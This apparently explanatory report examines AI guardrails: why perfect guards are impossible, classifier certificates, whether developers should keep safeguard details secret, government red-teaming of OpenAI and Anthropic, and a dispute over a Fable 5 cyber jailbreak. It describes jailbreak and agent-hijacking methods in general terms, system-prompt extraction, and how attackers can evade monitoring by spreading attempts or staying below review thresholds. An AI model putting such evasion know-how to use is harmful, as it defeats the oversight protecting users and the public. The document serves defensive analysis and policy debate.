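*Q* breaks the rule exactly when *P* eventually stops. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any given program stops or runs for ever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. Making the guard cleverer or using a language model as the guard doesn't help, because the guard is still a program.

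Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a list of corrections would make it perfect, which undecidability rules out. The theorem follows from decades-old results. Amer and colleagues add a careful account of what it means for guardrails and where it stops applying.

### What escapes the theorem

A guard that blocks too much can still be completely safe. The theorem shows that no guard can both block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted, but a guard that blocks every output does block everything forbidden. A more useful guard could run each program in a closed environment to see what it does, and pass only programs that must finish within a known number of steps. But any guard that catches everything forbidden under an undecidable policy must also block infinitely many harmless outputs, which Amer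 and colleagues note may include warnings or remedies that somebody needs.

The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to models that limit output length, as every commercial model does. If outputs can have at most *n* symbols, there are only finitely many of them, so a finite list of the forbidden ones is a perfect guard. This is little practical help, because nobody may be able to write down the list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and for an undecidable policy no general method can produce the correct list for every *n*.

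The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, so it doesn't show that guardrails are useless. Infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare in use. Suppose 99.9% of a system's traffic comes from a huge but finite collection of outputs. A guard that passes the permitted members of that collection and blocks everything else lets no forbidden output through, and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of traffic. The same argument works for any percentage below 100, although no single method can construct all of these guards.

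A low error rate, like a good average score on a test set, does not protect against someone who looks for the mistakes. Suppose a share α of uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability σ and then cause damage of at least λ. The expected damage per use is then at least α × σ × λ, whatever the average error on other traffic. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success causes $50 million of damage, the expected damage is at least $50 per use.

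Some rules can be enforced perfectly. A simple program can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, though it will miss any paraphrase. A monitor that watches a program's actions as they happen is more useful. Nobody can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete the database, but a monitor can stop the delete command when the program tries to issue it. The monitor needs a precise list of forbidden actions, and it must see every action and be able to block it. Because this enforcement can be exact, there is a strong argument for controlling what an agent may do as well as what it may write. The method fails when an otherwise ordinary action has harmful content, such as an email with dangerous instructions, because the monitor then has to judge the text.

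### Formal certificates for toxicity classifiers

A less ambitious aim is to prove something about one particular classifier. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* with three toxic-text classifiers they had trained, based on the older language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

They didn't try to cover every possible sentence. They ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through each classifier and recorded the list of numbers that its last layer receives. Each prompt becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and the researchers drew a box around the points. The last layer works like a linear probe, with a weight *w*ᵢ for each number *x*ᵢ and a constant *b*, so the score rises with the weighted total. If *x*ᵢ lies between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ everywhere in the box, the lowest possible total is

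*z* = Σᵢ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

If even this lowest total scores above the threshold, the classifier will flag every point in the box, including points nobody has tested.

No classifier passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. This result adds little to ordinary testing, because some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.13 to 0.80, and a box that contains such a prompt can't pass. The certificate would be more informative for a classifier that caught all the known examples.

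Kezins and colleagues also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the toxic points and calculated what share of that distribution each classifier would flag. The table compares this coverage with results on 200 test prompts, half of them toxic. It uses two thresholds, one that balances false alarms against missed toxic prompts and one low enough to catch every toxic test prompt.

| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic prompts caught, of 100 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 | Calculated coverage |
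|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Balanced | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | Low | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | Balanced | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | Low | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both the same | 100 | 3 | 80% |

At the balanced thresholds, BERT and GPT-2 caught almost the same number of toxic prompts, but coverage was 55% for BERT and 90% for GPT-2. The calculation therefore measures something that a small test misses, perhaps how many toxic prompts lie just above the threshold. BERT reached full coverage only at a threshold where it also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless prompts, so a nearly unusable classifier would look perfect if judged by the certificate alone.

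The coverage figures describe points drawn from the fitted distribution, but attackers don't draw their prompts from it. The method examines only the last layer and covers only harms that resemble the examples. The certificate applies only to the region that the researchers measured, so a jailbreak that makes the earlier layers represent a toxic request as harmless could move the request outside that region.

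## Why the details are kept confidential, and whether secrecy helps

Kezins and colleagues trained their own toxicity classifiers, so they could calculate what the classifiers would miss. Outsiders can't do the same for the guardrails on the largest commercial models, because the developers keep the classifiers and much else confidential. Developers do publish a good deal, so the dispute is mostly about which details they should withhold.

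### What developers publish and what they withhold

The table covers the leading developers, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Kind of detail | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Anthropic's constitution, Usage Policy and list of cybersecurity requests; OpenAI's Model Spec | Detailed policies on weapons; most of OpenAI's policies for each category of harm |
| System prompts | Anthropic's own | Many of those that business customers write |
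| Classifiers | Research papers on their design; the weights of a few, such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | Weights and thresholds of the classifiers on the largest commercial models |
| Training data | How Anthropic generates its examples | Most of the examples |
| Monitoring | Its existence and general purpose | The exact signals that lead to a review or a ban |
| Tests | Summary scores, hours of red-teaming, counts of serious failures | Most transcripts, full results and marking schemes |
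| Successful attacks | General types | Working prompts |

Much of the right-hand column comes from two September 2025 posts in which Anthropic and OpenAI listed what they had shared with government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions details of its guardrails' architecture, known vulnerabilities, live classifier scores, and a content policy detailed enough to name specific prohibited requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions prototype guardrails, internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its monitors.

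Some published documents leave out a useful figure. In its redacted safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that the four people who answered all eight questions in its chemical-weapons challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It also warns that the deployed classifiers are smaller and have a lower target for false positives, so they may be easier to beat. Anthropic doesn't give the target, so readers can't estimate how much weaker the deployed system may be.

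OpenAI's summary scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a language model to check whether answers were unsafe under the company's policy. Readers who can't see that policy can use the scores to compare two OpenAI models, but can't tell what OpenAI counted as unsafe.

How much detail companies give also depends on timing. A few weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI described part of the model's defences only as "additional protections against misuse" and promised more in the system card. Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

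### The reasons developers give

Anthropic said it redacted its safeguards report to protect company secrets, withhold unfinished analyses and avoid helping attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to redact or summarise safeguard information "to protect intellectual property or safety" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Of these reasons, unfinished analyses are the easiest to address, since a company can label results as preliminary or publish them later.

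The most serious reason for keeping the details confidential is that they would help attackers. An attacker who knows what a classifier looks for can skip the attempts that would fail. Secrecy also makes monitoring more effective, because an attacker without a copy of the classifier has to experiment on the live service, where each failure may get the account flagged. OpenAI reports that late in the 2025 tests, AISI's experts set off many flags before they had a working universal jailbreak. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, but in normal use the flags would probably have led to a ban. With a copy of all the guardrails, the experts could have practised on their own machines and used the service only once the attack worked.

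Attackers can still succeed without inside knowledge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping the design secret adds little protection to guardrails that weak. Attackers can also spread their failed attempts over many accounts, as Alibaba spread its copying of Claude.

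Some of the material is also dangerous in itself. Developers train a chemical-weapons classifier on forbidden questions and answers, and publishing those would defeat its purpose. A marking scheme can be dangerous too, because Anthropic graded answers in its chemical-weapons challenge by checking for specific technical details, and a list of those details would be a partial guide to the task. This is a very good reason to withhold the examples, but it doesn't apply to facts about them, such as how many there are, which languages they cover and how often the classifier gets similar ones wrong.

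Developers also want to protect trade secrets. A guardrail that stops attacks without annoying customers is expensive to build and commercially valuable. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools* that Claude had become popular with businesses partly because of its reputation for strong safety controls. If competitors could copy such controls for free, a company might invest less in them.

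Software companies used the same argument against openness in computer security for decades, but openness grew and doesn't seem to have done the industry serious harm. AI developers have also released more than you would expect if the argument were right. Anthropic published the design of the classifiers that need the least computing power. OpenAI released two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which did about as well as the company's internal tool on two public tests of content moderation. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, both versions scored 82.9% on one test, compared with 82.8% for the internal tool. On the other, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, compared with 81.3%. Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason to refuse access to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

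The last reason is that some of the information belongs to someone else, often a government. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear misuse with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Such an agency may know which questions indicate a real weapons project, and if a developer published them, the agency would probably stop helping. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers redact an outside evaluator's findings in some cases, including when they contain confidential information from third parties.

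But a developer can keep an agency's knowledge secret and still publish how often the resulting classifier makes mistakes. It can also share the method with other developers without publishing it. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promises to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include its main competitors.

### The reasons critics infer

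Critics suspect that developers also keep details secret because they fear lawsuits and want to protect their reputations. Developers don't usually give either reason, so the evidence is indirect.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a known weakness "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". This gives companies a motive not to document flaws, and presumably not to publish them either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away from the bill, and that Anthropic lobbied against it. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that it redacted any particular detail for that reason. Secrecy would also be an unreliable defence, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents.

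Concern for reputation is partly defensible, because developers who had to publish every unflattering result might look less hard for problems. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues discuss this risk for models that companies use internally. They suggest that developers share embarrassing findings confidentially with regulators or other trusted reviewers, and argue that finding weaknesses early is probably worth the remaining embarrassment. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer couldn't redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

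Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that concern for reputation explains much of the secrecy, because some bug bounties require confidentiality even about flaws the developer has fixed. This is a fair point, since a fixed flaw is much less useful to attackers. But OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, and a company concerned only with its image would have left that out.

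Outsiders usually can't tell why a company redacted something. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted an incident in its 2026 risk report. The missing text might help an attacker or only embarrass Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so when the article appeared.

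### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers debated secrecy long before AI systems existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military communications, proposed that a good encryption system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later reduced this to "the enemy knows the system being used".

Kerckhoffs's principle allows for some secrecy, but the secret should be a part of the system that is easy to replace. In a cipher, that part is the key, which is short, can differ between users, and can be changed quickly if it is stolen. The design is much harder to replace because everybody who uses the system depends on it, and it can leak through staff, customers or captured equipment.

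Security specialists call reliance on a secret design "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) set out the case against it in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* and consider how far that case applies to AI. They concede that secrecy can help a company that has already built the best protections it can, because an attacker must first spend time finding out how the system works.

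Critics object to secrecy as the main protection. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, so a company that relies on secrecy may be less safe than it believes. Secrecy also shuts out people who would have found and reported flaws. The US standards agency NIST runs public competitions for new cryptographic methods, and entrants must publish their full designs so that other cryptographers can try to break them. Companies then use the winning methods even in products whose wider design they keep secret.

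Publishing an attack can also change how a field behaves. In the 2000s several organisations, including AOL and Netflix, released user data with the names removed, believing this made it anonymous. Researchers identified people in the data and published their methods. Nobody could undo the releases, but organisations became more reluctant to publish such data. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much a dataset reveals about any one person.

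Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open software is safer only if people study it and its developers fix flaws promptly. They also say that the case for openness doesn't require a company to publish every detail. Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately and publish after a delay, so the developer has time to fix it.

### Why a learned model is different

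Publishing a software flaw makes sense because a programmer can usually correct the faulty code and send out a patch, but a neural network has no faulty line to correct. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the American policy group ARI, explains why. A classifier learns a boundary between categories, such as harmful and harmless, in a space with a huge number of dimensions. Training examples show roughly where the boundary should run, but they can't cover every possible input. Researchers have shown, for instance, that carefully designed stickers can keep a car's vision system from recognising a stop sign that any person would recognise.

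Developers can retrain a model on each failure they find, but they can't list the failures that remain. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on such attacks who works at Anthropic, has said that the field wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere". If he is right, a published attack might help attackers for longer than it helps defenders. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that, for this reason, AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security. A biologist who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous can't patch the human immune system against it.

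Google has similarly said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions have some support. Anthropic has repaired whole classes of weakness by redesigning its classifiers, but AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI had fixed all the earlier ones.

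The difference between software and learned models is therefore a good reason not to publish working attacks too early, but a much weaker reason to hide everything else. A developer that can't list its model's weaknesses also can't know how well secrecy is hiding them, and it needs outside help more to find them.

Hall and colleagues identify another difference that they think has no good parallel in security. Developers train and judge AI systems by metrics, and a metric becomes less informative once people can optimize for it. If OpenAI published the prompts in its hardest safety tests, other developers could train on them, and attackers could study them for hints about what OpenAI had not tested. This is a good reason to keep some test questions private, as examiners do, but publishing the results doesn't spoil the test in the same way.

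### System prompts and open classifiers

System prompts are the clearest example of a secret that is hard to keep. In February 2023, within days of the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, a student got it to reveal its instructions, including its code name, Sydney. A developer can't sensibly rely on a secret that a persuasive user can extract from its product. Anthropic, which publishes its prompts, doesn't count their extraction as a cybersecurity risk.

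Publishing prompts can also help outsiders notice a bad change. Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after somebody altered one without authorisation and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. These cases are weak evidence on whether publishing prompts makes jailbreaks easier, because nobody measured it. A prompt that lists exactly what to refuse, or that contains a password, would be riskier to publish.

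Classifier weights are a harder case. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Mila institute in Montreal, told Fortune that open classifiers would help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker who has the weights can use a program to try hundreds of thousands of prompts without anyone noticing. Attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed ones too, so the release could in theory weaken guardrails that OpenAI keeps private.

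Other experts thought the risk was worth taking. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway, so giving developers a tool against less determined ones was useful. His group had recently discovered by accident a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

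The classifiers had been out for only about a week when Nolan collected these opinions, so all of them are predictions. Trager's example is evidence that secrecy had not made the closed systems safe, though the rate might have been higher without it. OpenAI also did not release its own policies, so an attacker can use gpt-oss-safeguard to study how such a model applies a policy but doesn't have the rules OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

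### What government testers found with inside access

The best evidence on both sides comes from OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies gave the testers non-public information. The testers found flaws, and the companies fixed many of them.

AISI began testing OpenAI's guardrails against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again, with meetings about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to each by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policy, or retraining its classifiers. Several flaws were in the configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave the system without passing through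 moderation. In AISI's view, the guardrails were substantially stronger by the end.

CAISI looked at a different risk, that somebody might hijack ChatGPT Agent while it was working for a user. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand the architecture, and it later attacked the released version. The team found two flaws that at first seemed harmless because other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. By combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, the team got past those protections about half the time. A real attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

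Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, along with models that had no guardrails. The testers found universal jailbreaks, including some that disguised harmful material in ways the classifiers didn't detect. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually. In one case it decided a patch would not be enough and redesigned the system to address the whole class of attack.

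These results support both the security field's view that outside scrutiny improves a system and the developers' view that inside knowledge makes attacks easier. Anthropic says its documents let testers concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly", and that live classifier scores helped them refine their attacks. OpenAI thinks some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says the non-public tools and details helped.

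These are all the participants' own judgements, and none of the participants measured how much time the access saved. A proper test would give two equally skilled teams the same guardrails and the same number of hours, but only one team the policy and the scores. Feedback seems to have helped in Anthropic's chemical-weapons challenge. The participants who succeeded on the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of marking from the automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

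In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, combined the basic building blocks of known jailbreaks at random and compared the results with combinations that experts had chosen. This separates the effect of skill from that of brute force, but it does not show what an attacker would gain from the developer's own documents.

### What secrecy might be worth

The simplified damage model for safety cases can show what a developer would learn from the missing measurement. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find while the details are secret. Publishing them halves that time, but outsiders then report flaws, and repairing those flaws triples it. The table gives the extra damage per year, where *m* is again the attackers' average patience.

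| Situation | Time to find a jailbreak | Impatient attackers (*m* = 2 hours) | Patient attackers (*m* = 40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details secret | 7 hours | $15 million | $420 million |
| Details published, no repairs yet | 3.5 hours | $87 million | $458 million |
| Details published, repairs made | 10.5 hours | $3 million | $385 million |

Before the repairs, publication raises the damage from impatient attackers almost sixfold but the damage from patient ones by only 9%. Secrecy therefore seems to do most of its work against people who would soon have given up. Afterwards, damage is lower than it was under secrecy for both groups. In general, if publication multiplies the search time by *s* and the repairs that follow multiply it by *g*, publication reduces the damage in the long run when

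*s* × *g* > 1

In the example, *s* is 0.5 and *g* is 3, so the product is 1.5. If the repairs had made the search take only 1.5 times as long, the product would be 0.75, and secrecy would have been the better choice. Nobody has measured either number for a commercial guardrail, and both probably vary from one detail to another.

The middle row of the table is the dangerous stage, because attackers can use the information immediately while repairs take time. By sharing details with trusted testers first, as the companies did in 2025, developers can get many of the repairs without passing through that stage. But a few invited teams will miss things that a large community would find, and the public has to take their word for the results. Testers can also leak information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*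 that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

### Which secrets protect and which mainly prevent checking

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues set out three levels of detail that a developer might give an evaluator about its guardrails. The minimal level lists the guardrails, the types of incident the developer tracks and the known vulnerabilities. The substantial level adds the filters' architecture, thresholds and performance. The comprehensive level adds direct access to the classifiers and the safety training data, including attack prompts.

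The levels suit an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but they are less useful for deciding what to tell the public. A list of known vulnerabilities is at the lowest level, although it could be the most dangerous item if it is specific. Performance figures are at the same level as the architecture of the filters, although the figures would help an attacker much less. A better test for publication is how much each detail would help an attacker and how much it would help an honest checker. The answers in the table are judgements, since few rest on direct measurements.

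| Detail | Value to an attacker | Value to a checker | Main effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreaks that still succeed | Very high | Low, once the developer has them | Protects |
| Classifier weights and live scores | High | High | Protects, but limits testing |
| Harmful training examples and marking schemes | High | Moderate | Protects |
| Signals that trigger account reviews | High | Moderate | Protects |
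| Numerical thresholds | Low without the scores | Low without the error rates | Little either way |
| General rules on what the system blocks | Low | High | Prevents checking |
| System prompts without sensitive details | Low | Moderate | Prevents checking |
| Overall detection and false positive rates | Low | High | Prevents checking |
| Number and severity of failures in testing | Low | High | Prevents checking |

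Monitoring signals are among the most sensitive details because somebody who knows them can stay just below the level that triggers a review. A bank has the same reason not to publish the exact pattern of payments that makes it suspect fraud. Having a classifier's weights would mainly let an attacker practise unobserved. How a developer trains a model's general behaviour is less sensitive. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues observe that such information rarely reveals a specific vulnerability, whereas details of a particular monitor or classifier could.

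Thresholds get more attention than they deserve. If Anthropic announced that a classifier blocks anything with a score above 0.7, an attacker who can't see the scores would learn almost nothing. A researcher would learn little either, because the same threshold could be strict or lax depending on how the classifier assigns scores. The researcher needs the detection and false positive rates instead.

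Publishing error rates gives attackers some help. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show that its monitor did better on biology than on cybersecurity, so an attacker might have more luck with cybersecurity. But attackers could find that out by trying, and OpenAI evidently thought the figures were safe to publish. A breakdown by language and technique would be riskier because it could direct people to the monitor's weakest point. A developer could publish the overall rates and give the breakdown only to evaluators.

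By this test, some of what Anthropic withholds would be fairly safe to publish, such as the number of harmful requests that its safety margin stops and the detection rates of its biology classifier before and after retraining. Neither seems likely to help somebody build a jailbreak. The case for publishing the general rules is even stronger, because Anthropic has already published them for cybersecurity, where it treats the risk as severe.

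Some secrets also become less valuable over time. Publishing a jailbreak is dangerous while it works, but much less so after the developer fixes the flaw, provided the fix also stops paraphrases of the prompt. The developer can test paraphrases before anyone publishes, and can describe the type of attack without printing the prompt. Both companies did roughly this in September 2025, when they described the flaws the government testers had found and said they had fixed or were fixing them.

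## How newly found failures are reported, judged and fixed

A guardrail can fail after release in a way that no tester found. Somebody then has to tell the developer, who has to judge how serious the failure is and fix it without blocking too much ordinary work. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline for almost three weeks because of a disagreement over how serious one failure was.

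### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, only to selected partners. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's guardrails without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House, according to POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that the administration had asked the company for feedback.

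The next day, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and made no commitment. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is informed" letter, which applied only to Anthropic. Since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

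More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and on June 26 the government let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

It returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

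### What the two sides said about the bypass

Officials thought the bypass was serious and that Anthropic was not treating it seriously enough. A White House official told POLITICO that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

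Anthropic described the bypass as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later tested eight models on the one exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone.

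This is a strong argument about how much danger the bypass added, but it doesn't show that the guardrail worked. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy lists exploit development among the uses that Fable should block, so the classifiers seem to have missed something they were meant to catch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, and the company described the exploit code on June 30.

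The two sides also disagreed about what had happened that day. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken. Anthropic had acknowledged that risk at launch, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reports the company's reply that the government had explicitly approved the release.

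### What outsiders could not check

The main dispute was over what the bypass had unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The first account would mean that the guardrail had failed completely, while Anthropic's would mean that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

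Outsiders couldn't tell which was right because Amazon's report was not public and Amazon declined to discuss it. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the security executive who later criticised Anthropic's strict guardrails. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Her opinion is useful because she has no record of defending Anthropic's guardrails, but it is one person's opinion, and Anthropic chose to show her the report.

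The government's evidence was even less accessible. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and nobody published the NSA's assessment. Reuters saw a copy of the order, but the government had not released it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter restricted all foreign nationals, although the rule it cited was about military intelligence users from certain countries. The essay added that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how companies provide AI models.

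The repair is also hard to assess. Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, or how much the wording of those attempts differed from Amazon's. The company says researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new guardrails and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is unclear why the export controls were necessary. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift them.

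Some independent evidence came four weeks later, when FAR.AI estimated how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. This supports Anthropic's claims about the repaired product, but it can't show how strong the guardrails were in June.

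### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
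| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn a known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

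Capability gain and ease of weaponisation measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that helps even expert hackers scores high on capability gain, but it scores low on ease if using it takes a lot of practice with language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score. If the model lists 50 supposed flaws and only an expert can pick out the three real ones, the attacker still needs that expertise.

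The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level: none or informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

Graders may then use their judgement to raise the level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with others. A developer therefore can't lower a calculated level because, say, its account monitoring would probably have caught the attacker, though it can still give low scores on the four axes to begin with.

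### Log4Shell in December 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of companies used. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If a jailbreak had made an AI model find Log4Shell that month, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into servers around the world that defenders didn't know about. Anthropic assumes here that no other tool or model could have found the flaw. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The grader would stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

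The 2021 case also shows why graders need to be able to raise a level. If the jailbreak had found only Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered its total score even though Log4Shell was one of the most dangerous flaws in years. A grader could correct this, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as one of its reasons for raising the level.

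Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for judging how much harm that one jailbreak adds. But those tools include other companies' models, so a developer's jailbreaks are rated less severe when its competitors release capable models with weak guardrails. If several developers each decide that a jailbreak is harmless because the others' models provide the same help, none has much reason to fix it. The FAR.AI results suggest that this is a practical problem, since two of the four models tested were very cheap to break.

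The scale alone could not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the facts a grader would need. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would probably be rated CJS-0, because every other model tested matched the result. If the workaround gave access to all of Mythos's cyber abilities, as the other account holds, it would score high for both capability gain and breadth. A shared scale would still have helped the two sides see which facts to establish first.

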